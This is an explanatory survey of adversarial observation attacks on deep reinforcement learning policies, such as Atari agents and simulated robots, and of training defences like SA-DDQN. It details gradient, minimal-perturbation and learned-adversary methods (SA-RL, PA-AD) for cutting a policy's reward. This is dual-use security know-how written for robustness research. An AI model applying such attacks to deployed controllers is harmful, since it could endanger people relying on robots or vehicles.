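# Adversarial vulnerabilities of deep reinforcement learning policies: worst-case distributional shift and feature sensitivity

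## How a trained policy reads its observations and why small changes can mislead it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the policy is the rule it has learned for mapping each observation to an action. Such policies play video games and Go at a superhuman level, and researchers have also used them to control robots and cars. Like neural networks that classify images, they can be misled by changes to the input that no person would notice. One such change can make a trained policy choose a bad action, and a series of them can eliminate most or all of its reward.

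### A policy that plays from the screen

Atari 2600 games are the usual test bed for this research. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design, the deep Q-network (DQN), on seven of them. It beat earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The state of the game is everything held in memory by the emulator (the program that imitates the old console), such as the ball's position and speed. The agent cannot access this memory. Its observation is the image on the screen, and its reward is the change in the score, which is +1 for winning a rally and -1 for losing one. A game runs to 21 points, so the total reward lies between -21 and +21. The agent's actions are the moves the joystick allows, and games on this console have between 4 and 18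 of them.

The raw screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The agent turns it grey, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going; the stack makes movement visible, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. One observation is therefore a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. (Papers usually write $s$ for this stack and call it the state, although it is really only a picture of the state.)

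The network passes these values through two layers of small sliding filters and a layer of 256 units, and ends in one output per action. Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The quantity that the network tries to estimate is

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right],$$

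where $\pi$ is a policy and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action with the highest Q-value is the greedy action, and that is the one the trained agent takes.

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small the margin. Suppose the network gives 0.52 to "up" and 0.50 to "down". Anything that reduces that difference by slightly more than 0.02 makes the paddle move down instead, even if each estimate stays nearly right.

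### Perturbations and budgets

An observation perturbation changes the policy's input without changing the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal definition. An adversary, which may be a person or the worst possible measurement error, replaces the observation $s$ with $\nu(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on the true $s$. In the paper's example, a GPS error does not move a car, but the car plans its route from the wrong place and may hit a wall. Observation perturbations differ from opponents who behave so as to confuse a policy, poisoned training data, and changed physics, such as a different mass or friction, because they leave the other players, the completed training and the environment's rules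 unchanged.

Without a limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, because an adversary could replace the observation with a black screen. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and a norm, which measures the size of the whole change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses three norms and matches their budgets, so that each allows as much total change as moving each of the $d$ input values by $\epsilon$. For an Atari observation with $d$ = 28,224 and $\epsilon$ = 1/255, the limits are as follows.

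| Norm | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest change to any one value | $\epsilon$ ≈ 0.0039 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length of the change | $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ ≈ 0.66 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of all the changes | $\epsilon d$ ≈ 111 |

The figure 1/255 comes from how computers store pictures. An ordinary 8-bit image records brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). When that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one grey level becomes 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of that size lets each pixel change by up to one level in either direction, independently of the others, so a pixel at level 100 may end up anywhere between 99 and 101. A viewer would see no difference even if every pixel changed.

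An adversary with the matching $\ell_1$ budget can instead change about 111 values from black to white and leave the rest untouched, which is plainly visible. In one Pong example from Huang and colleagues, the best use of the $\ell_1$ budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Most of the later literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### From image classifiers to policies

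This weakness was first found in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where black to white is also 1) left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

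How can so little change do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a piece of arithmetic. Take a linear function $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs, whose weights have average size $m$. Now move every input by $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the effects add, and the output moves by

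$$\epsilon\, m\, n .$$

Each input changes by at most $\epsilon$, but the total effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. For 28,224 inputs and a budget of 1/255, it is about $111\,m$, the same as turning 111 pixels of average weight from black to white. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, a typical random change moves the output by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about $0.66\,m$, which is 168 times less.

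Deep networks are not linear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual building blocks make them behave almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges that claim. It computes exactly how networks behave along straight lines through input space, and reports markedly more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Tiny changes can still add up over a large input, but this is probably not the only reason they mislead trained networks.

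In 2017 two groups independently found the same weakness in policies. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The last two produce a network that outputs action probabilities directly. The researchers trained five policies for each game and algorithm, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten plays. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the scores of other policies for the same game, though less than perturbations computed on those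 policies themselves.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding removes the perturbation if the input is converted back to an 8-bit image. The small size of the change makes the result more striking as a finding about networks, but it is less of a practical threat because an attacker would have to alter the values after image processing and before they reach the network.

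*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared optimised perturbations with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from 42 by 42 pixel frames. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, and only noise of 0.05 or more did severe damage. Optimised perturbations succeeded at far lower levels; the comparison used sizes of 0.001 and 0.005.

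Later attacks were stronger. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 to attack Q-networks trained without any defence. The average Pong score fell from +21 to -21, the lowest possible. Scores also fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway, where the player gets a chicken across a road, and from about 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

Losses as large as those on Atari do not occur in every environment. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran a common set of attacks on three types of agent in two other environments, with budgets from 0 to 0.05. They divided the average performance across budgets by the performance without attack, so that 1 means no loss. On LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, a DQN agent scored 0.79 under the simplest attack and an agent trained with SAC (soft actor-critic) scored 0.59 under a stronger one. On a simulated motorway, no undefended agent scored below 0.96. The number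 of inputs cannot explain this difference, since the motorway agents receive 25 numbers and the LunarLander agents only 8. One motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, and also under every defence that altered its observations. One would expect this of a policy that does much the same thing whatever it observes.

### Harm without labels, and errors that spread

An image classifier's errors can be counted because each image has a correct label, but nobody has labeled the correct action for each frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the trained policy plays well and used its preferred action as the label. Their perturbations push the network away from that action.

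Changing the policy's greedy action is a reasonable goal for an attack but a poor measure of harm, because a different action need not be worse. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, which are up, down and nothing. A perturbation that swaps one "up" action for the other changes the greedy action without reducing the agent's reward. Korkmaz (2021) concludes more generally, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, that the reward the agent finally obtains is the only objective measure of its performance. Experimenters therefore have to run whole episodes with and without the perturbation and compare the total rewards.

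The other difference is that a policy's mistake affects what it observes next, while misclassifying one photograph has no influence on the next. If the policy moves a paddle the wrong way, the paddle is in the wrong place in the next frame, and the policy has to choose again from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory.

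How badly small deviations compound depends on the task. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) started a simulated two-legged walker from almost identical positions, with its torso angle shifted by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged, and their total rewards varied widely. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the rewards converged again under all three training algorithms they tried. They changed the walker's true state rather than its observation, so the experiment isolates the effect of a small deviation from whatever caused it.

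The timing of perturbations also matters. Kos and Song perturbed Pong frames only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high, which usually means that a point is about to be scored. About 120 perturbed frames per episode, timed this way, reduced the agent's reward much more than about 125 spread evenly. The number of perturbed frames or changed actions is therefore a weak predictor of lost reward.

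### Two questions about the same network

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) studies which change to a trained policy's observations would hurt its performance most (worst-case distributional shift) and which parts of the observation its decisions depend on (feature sensitivity).

A distributional shift is any difference between the observations a policy met in training and those it meets later. Dust on a camera lens causes one, and so does random noise. A worst-case distributional shift is one that somebody has optimised, within a budget, to do the most harm. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with the $\ell_\infty$ norm as the limit, it is the $\nu$ that solves

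$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad \|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Solving this over a whole episode is hard. Korkmaz works with a smaller problem that concerns one decision at a time, and looks for the minimal perturbation, the shortest change that alters the greedy action:

$$\min_{s'}\ \|s'-s\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a Q(s',a)\ne\arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

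The upper formula gives the greatest loss of reward that a change of a fixed size can cause. The lower formula gives the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action. That action need not be worse, so the change may be harmless.

Feature sensitivity is how much the policy's decision, or its Q-values, change when one part or direction of the input changes. An experimenter might measure it by blacking out one pixel at a time and recording how much the Q-values change, which gives a sensitivity map of the screen. High sensitivity is not a fault in itself, since a Pong policy has to respond to the ball. It becomes suspicious when the decision depends on a part of the screen that has no bearing on play.

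For a linear function, both questions have the same answer, because the weights $w$ are the sensitivities and the worst change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\epsilon$ times their signs. In a deep network, the sensitivities change with the input and pixels act in combination, so a sensitivity map made one pixel at a time may not reveal the worst joint change. Adversarial training prepares a policy for worst-case perturbations, and Korkmaz used both methods to examine whether it removes the policy's sensitivities or moves them elsewhere.

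## Computing the worst-case perturbation, from one decision to a whole episode

Some attacks treat each observation separately and are meant only to change the policy's action at that moment. Others are planned over a whole episode to reduce the total reward. The single-decision methods are older, come mostly from work on image classifiers, and serve as building blocks for the whole-episode ones.

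### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, needs a single gradient. The gradient of a function of the observation is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the function changes as one input value increases slightly.

To apply the method to a policy, an attacker needs a function (a loss) that rises as the policy moves away from its preferred action. The greedy action itself will not do. It stays the same under almost every tiny change of the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and took the cross-entropy against the greedy action $a^*$:

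$$p_a(s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad J(s)=-\log p_{a^*}(s).$$

They used these probabilities only to compute perturbations, and the agent went on taking the greedy action. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the perturbed observation is

$$s' = s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

This is the worst change for a linear function, with the slopes of $J$ in place of the weights. Differentiating $J$ gives

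$$\nabla_s J(s)=\sum_{a\neq a^*}p_a(s)\,\big[\nabla_s Q(s,a)-\nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\big],$$

so the step raises the other actions' Q-values relative to that of the greedy action, and the closest competitors count most. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. With an $\ell_1$ budget, the method changes only the inputs with the steepest slopes, each as far as the brightness range allows, until the budget runs out.

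FGSM uses its whole budget every time, even if a tenth of it would have changed the action. It also relies on the slopes at $s$ staying the same up to $s'$, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that they change between the two.

### Many smaller steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. It starts at $s^0=s$ and repeats

$$s^{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(s^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s^k)\big)\Big),$$

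where $\alpha$ is a step size, usually smaller than $\epsilon$. The clipping operation takes any input that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value and puts it back at the limit. The action $a^*$ in $J$ remains the one that the policy preferred for the original observation. (The name says "descent" although the method climbs, because minimising $-J$ is the same as maximising $J$.)

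PGD limits the size of the perturbation as FGSM does, but it can change direction between steps, so it usually finds a more harmful perturbation of the same size. This requires one gradient computation per step for every frame of the game. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps in the attacks that lowered Pong scores from +21 to -21. They also tried fifty steps on their most resistant Atari agents, and the rewards fell no further. Running more steps is a useful check, since a policy can look robust merely because the attack stopped too early.

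### Searching for the smallest change

The method that Carlini and Wagner devised for image classifiers in 2017 has no budget to use up. It looks for the minimal perturbation. Gradient methods cannot directly handle the condition that the greedy action must change, because the action switches abruptly. The search therefore replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{s'}\; c\cdot L(s')+\|s'-s\|_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is a cost that falls as the original action loses its lead. For a Q-network, one natural choice is the lead itself,

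$$L(s')=\max\Big(Q(s',a^*)-\max_{a\neq a^*}Q(s',a),\;0\Big),$$

which reaches zero as soon as another action draws level. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the cheapest solution is a change that leaves the action as it was. If it is very large, size hardly counts during the search and the perturbation may come out longer than necessary.

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz used this search and required the perturbation to change the greedy action without changing any pixel by 1/255 or more. Korkmaz chose the Carlini–Wagner method because other researchers had used it to break several proposed defences. Korkmaz then compared the spatial frequencies of the resulting perturbations.

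A search for the minimal perturbation may stop at a change that is only the smallest in its neighbourhood, because a deep network has many local minima. The length of that change is an upper bound on the true minimum. If the search finds no perturbation within a budget, one may still exist.

The elastic-net method adds a second measure of size:

$$\min_{s'}\; c\cdot L(s')+\lambda_1\|s'-s\|_1+\lambda_2\|s'-s\|_2^2 .$$

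The extra $\ell_1$ term makes the perturbation sparser, meaning that it leaves more inputs unchanged. The squared term alone penalizes a pixel change of 0.001 a hundred times less than a change of 0.01, so very small changes add almost no penalty and the search makes them everywhere. The $\ell_1$ term applies the same penalty per unit however small the change, so a pixel changes only if that reduces $c\cdot L$ by more than $\lambda_1$ per unit.

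Sparser perturbations can do more damage than denser ones of the same length. In the paper on features shared between games, Korkmaz computed Carlini–Wagner perturbations and the sparser elastic-net perturbations afresh in every state, and rescaled each one to a fixed length. Random noise of that length destroyed only 3 to 8% of the attainable score. In TimePilot, elastic-net perturbations destroyed 82% of it and Carlini–Wagner perturbations 33%. In BankHeist, Carlini–Wagner perturbations did slightly more damage (69% against 65%), and in Pong both kinds destroyed nearly all of the score. These figures are averages over ten episodes.

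### A worked example with two actions

Suppose that a policy receives three inputs and chooses between two actions, with Q-values

$$Q(s,\text{up})=0.6s_1+0.1s_2+0.5s_3,\qquad Q(s,\text{down})=0.2s_1+0.5s_2+0.3s_3 .$$

At $s=(0.5,\,0.6,\,0.5)$ they are 0.61 and 0.55, so the policy moves up. The lead of "up" over "down" is

$$0.4s_1-0.4s_2+0.2s_3=0.06 .$$

An attacker has to remove slightly more than 0.06 from this lead. The smallest change that does this depends on how one measures size.

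| Norm | Change that makes the Q-values equal | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (-0.06, +0.06, -0.06) | 0.06 |
| $\ell_2$ | (-0.067, +0.067, -0.033) | 0.10 |
| $\ell_1$ | (-0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 |

Anything a little larger flips the action. FGSM with a budget of 0.06 produces exactly the change in the top row. With a budget of 0.05 it would reduce the lead to 0.01 and the policy would still move up. The $\ell_2$ row is the kind of change that the Carlini–Wagner search looks for: it moves each input in proportion to its weight. The $\ell_1$ row puts everything on a single input, and the $\ell_1$ term in the elastic-net method pulls the solution in that direction. (Raising $s_2$ by 0.15 would work equally well.)

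For any number of inputs, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that flips a linear policy with two actions is

$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{\text{lead}}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights of the lead, here 0.4, -0.4 and 0.2. The denominator grows with every input. If an Atari-sized observation of 28,224 values had weights of the same average size and the lead were still 0.06, a change of 0.0000064 per pixel would be enough. That is about one six-hundredth of a grey level.

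Holding the lead at 0.06 favours the attacker slightly, because a sum over more inputs is usually larger. If the inputs' contributions have random signs, the lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 5.8. The required change is then 0.0006 per pixel, still only a sixth of a grey level.

In a deep network, the gradient of the lead takes the place of the weights. It is accurate only close to $s$, so PGD and the minimal-perturbation searches keep recomputing it.

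### Why a changed action may cost nothing

Suppose an attacker alters one decision and the policy plays perfectly from the next frame on. By the definition of the Q-value, the expected loss is then

$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $a$ the one taken instead. This can be zero, as when two joystick moves have the same effect in Pong, or it can be most of the reward in the game. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, where neighbouring positions have much the same future, an agent can lose nearly all the information in its observation and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss of information makes a safe crossing virtually impossible.

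Altered decisions can be a poor predictor of lost reward, as in the Atari game JamesBond. When Korkmaz computed a new elastic-net perturbation in every state, it removed only 10% of the attainable score. A single perturbation, computed from one random state and then added to every frame of another episode, removed 61%. The recomputed perturbations led to different actions in every state, while the fixed one kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles.

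*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks on DQN agents in seven Atari games. The simpler attack pushes the policy towards any action other than its preferred one, while the other pushes it towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Targeting the lowest Q-value did more harm only in RoadRunner, where the agent scored 5,765, compared with 17,012 under the simpler attack. In Pong, the agent still won by 14 points when the attack targeted the lowest Q-value, but lost by 10 under the simpler attack. One likely reason is that a very small perturbation budget can often dislodge the best action but not force a particular bad one. Another may be that a network's Q-values are inaccurate for actions it seldom takes.

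For robots with continuous actions, such as motor forces, Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in an existing attack of this kind. It minimised $Q(s',\pi(s'))$, the value of the policy's action in the perturbed state. But the robot is still in $s$, so the attacker should minimise $Q(s,\pi(s'))$, and this version worked better. They also trained a new Q-function for the attack, with a penalty on abrupt changes, so that it wouldn't depend on a poor one left over from training. They named this the robust Sarsa attack, after the learning algorithm Sarsa. It is still short-sighted, because its Q-function estimates future reward on the assumption that nobody will perturb the observations again.

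### The state-adversarial decision process

Planning a whole sequence of perturbations requires a model that includes both the environment and the adversary. Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount $\gamma$. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds $B(s)$, the set of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. In their experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of $\epsilon$ from $s$.

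An adversary in this model is a fixed rule that picks one element of $B(s)$ for each true state $s$. If the policy $\pi$ is also fixed, its expected reward under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The false observation $\hat s$ appears only in the policy. The $V(s')$ on the right is itself a worst-case value, so the current choice of $\hat s$ accounts for every later perturbation. The single-decision attacks lack this term. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly, starting from any guess for $V$, converges to the true worst-case value. This is practical for a small table of states but not for Atari screens.

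A three-state toy environment shows what such an adversary can do. The best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two states. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, and when the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1. The policy then takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. A random policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot hurt it and it still earns some reward. The policy that is best without an adversary can therefore do worse than a random one when an adversary is present. If the policy can also adapt, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

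Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the loss. The largest drop in value is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\cdot D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size and $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, while no policy could lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in the first place. For a greedy policy, $D$ is 1 as soon as one action in one state can be flipped, and the bound then gives no information. It is useful mainly as a reason to keep $D$ small during training.

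### The strongest attacker is a reinforcement learner

With the policy held fixed, the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own. Its state is the true state $s$, and its action is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows. From its point of view the policy is simply part of the environment, and the probabilities and rewards become

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)R(s,a,s').$$

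The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, with a large penalty for showing the agent anything outside $B(s)$. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy under mild conditions. A strongest adversary therefore exists, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this result into an attack, which later papers call SA-RL. They illustrated it on a small grid with one target and several traps. The agent stores its values in a table, without a neural network, and walks straight to the target when there is no adversary. The adversary can only report a cell next to the true one, yet it makes the agent step into a trap repeatedly, so the total reward falls without limit.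 Some of the vulnerability therefore lies in the policy itself and would remain even if the network were perfectly smooth.

For larger problems the adversary is a neural network. At each time step it takes the true state as input and outputs a vector of changes. The algorithm clips these changes to the budget and passes the altered observation to the policy. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward $r$, and the adversary receives $-r$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the adversary. The attacker has to run the policy many times but never needs its weights or gradients. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best adversary.

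The test cases were simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, rewarded mostly for moving forward. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for policies with standard training. The last column shows results for PA-AD, a later attack by Sun and colleagues.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
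| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | -660 | -356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | -872 | -2,580 |

Under the robust Sarsa attack, the Ant and HalfCheetah almost stopped moving. Under SA-RL they moved in the opposite direction, which made their rewards negative. The perturbation budgets, between 0.05 and 0.15 on normalised inputs, are much larger than those in the Atari experiments. Even random noise of the same size reduced the Hopper's and the Walker's rewards by a third.

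SA-RL does poorly on images, because the adversary has to learn an output as large as the observation. For an Atari game that is a vector of 28,224 numbers for every frame. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) divides the work between two components. The "director" is a reinforcement learner that selects only which action the policy should be tricked into taking. The "actor" does not learn at all. It runs a single-decision attack to bring that action about, which for a Q-network means solving

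$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[Q(\hat s,\hat a)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}Q(\hat s,a)\Big]$$

for the director's chosen action $\hat a$. The director now has at most 18 options per frame. It learns from the agent's rewards which wrong action does lasting harm at which moment, such as one that leads the agent towards a trap several steps away. For policies that output probabilities, the director selects a direction in which to shift them and the actor pushes as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that this division loses nothing in principle, provided that both components solve their problems exactly. In practice the actor relies on gradients and finds only approximate solutions.

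On Atari the difference was large. With a budget of 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey level, PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to -21. SA-RL, after the same number of training steps, reduced it only to 20. In RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced an average score of 46,278 to zero with a budget of 0.0005. PA-AD did not always beat simple attacks by much. In Seaquest, it left the agent with 2,304 points, while a single-decision attack with momentum (which carries part of each step's direction over to the next) left it with 2,337, a negligible difference given how much scores varied between episodes. All the budgets used on DQN agents were 0.001 or less, so rounding to 8 bits would again have erased the perturbations.

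Neither learned attack is always stronger. SA-RL did more damage to the HalfCheetah in 2021, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also did more damage to the Hopper when newly trained policies were attacked. Those policies scored 79 points under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD. Training an adversary is itself a reinforcement learning run, and it can produce a weak attack. The lowest reward that a set of attacks achieves is therefore only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case reward, so it is sensible to run several attacks and report the lowest result.

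The attacks also require different kinds of access. PA-AD needs the policy's weights, and SA-RL needs to run the policy for many episodes. Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that recordings of safe behaviour can be enough for an attacker to cause safety violations, even with no other information about the particular robot controller (*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, 2026).

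### Normalised impact

Rewards in different games are on different scales, so a loss of 40 points is total defeat in Pong and barely noticeable in RoadRunner. Korkmaz puts them on one scale by defining the impact of a perturbation as

$$\text{Impact}=\frac{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\min}} .$$

$\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the trained agent's score without any perturbation, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score with the perturbation, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score when it takes the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. The percentages above for TimePilot, BankHeist, Pong and JamesBond are impacts in this sense.

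The result depends on the choice of minimum, which varies between papers. Li and colleagues divide the change in reward by the reward without attack, which amounts to using zero as the minimum. If an attack lowers a Pong agent's score from 21 to 0, the agent wins as many rallies as it loses. The attack's impact is 0.5 with -21 as the minimum, but with zero as the minimum the agent has lost 100% of its reward, and it would have lost 200% if its score had fallen to -21. On the Ant, where rewards can also be negative, Li and colleagues report a relative change of -1.577.

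With Korkmaz's minimum, the impact is closer to a share of what the agent could lose. But taking the worst action at each step need not produce the worst episode, just as a short-sighted attack is not the strongest one, so an attacker that plans ahead could in principle push the impact above 1. It is safest to compare papers by their raw scores.

### Which part of a world model to attack

The policies discussed so far map observations directly to actions. Dreamer-type agents instead compress each camera image into a short internal state, carry a memory from frame to frame, and use a learned world model to predict how the internal state will develop. An actor picks actions from this state, and a critic estimates future reward. An attacker can target any of these components.

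*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five targets on four Dreamer-type agents and 20 simulated tasks, half robotic manipulation and half general motor control. It ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD for each target, then counted how often each target gave the lowest performance across the 80 combinations of agent and task.

| Target | What the perturbation increases | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|
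| Value suppression | the critic's pessimism about future reward | 32 |
| Policy entropy | the randomness of the actions | 28 |
| Policy divergence | the difference from the normal action distribution | 12 |
| Latent drift | the distance from the normal internal state | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | the mismatch between predicted and observed internal state | 4 |

These counts show which attack came first, but not by how much. Attacks on dynamics consistency seldom came first, but on the motor control tasks they reduced the original Dreamer's average performance to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 under random noise.

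The success of value suppression is a little surprising. Zhang and colleagues had argued in 2020 against minimising a critic's estimate $V(s')$, because it measures the value of being in the state shown, not the value of acting on a false observation in the true state. The agents in the 2026 tests had also finished training, so errors in the critic's estimate could no longer affect the actor through training. The attack probably works because the actor and critic use the same internal state. An observation that lowers the critic's estimate probably resembles a situation in which the task is going wrong, and the actor then responds to that situation instead of the real one.

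The damage also depended on which frames were altered. On four of the motor control tasks, average performance under attacks on dynamics consistency was 0.55 when they altered every frame, 0.73 when they altered only the first half of the episode, 0.80 when they altered only the second half, and 0.94 when they altered every fourth frame. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm from early perturbations to the agent's memory, which carries the errors forward. That is plausible, but a simulated walker that falls in the first half also starts the second half on the ground, and the experiment does not separate these two causes.

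The performance figures are not comparable with Korkmaz's impact. They average over several budgets and divide by a fixed maximum, so an agent that scores lower without attack also looks less robust. Dreamer-Pro, which came last, had the lowest score without attack on the motor control tasks (859 out of 1,000, against 943 for the original Dreamer). The budgets were also far larger than in the Atari work. The smallest budget in the timing experiment was 0.04, or about ten grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

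## Training and filtering methods that make policies resist perturbations

The most direct defence is to attack a policy during training so that it learns from perturbed observations, but this works badly on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained Q-networks with half of all frames under attack. In Pong, the resulting network scored 10 points without attack, compared with 21 after standard training, and still scored -21 under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. On the Hopper, attacking half of the training steps reduced the reward without attack from 3,168 to 174. Perhaps the agent fails too often during training to see enough good play to learn from.

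More successful methods leave the agent's experience alone and add a term to the training loss.

### The SA-DDQN penalty

Q-learning normally tries to bring each $Q(s,a)$ close to the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. SA-DDQN adds a penalty for states in which some permitted observation would raise another action above the greedy action $a^*$. (Zhang and colleagues call the method SA-DQN. The extra D in later papers stands for double DQN, a variant with a second network that curbs overestimated values.) With $B(s)$ as the set of observations within the budget, the penalty for one state is

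$$\mathcal R(s)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a small positive margin. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\kappa$ times the average penalty, with $\kappa$ between 0.005 and 0.02.

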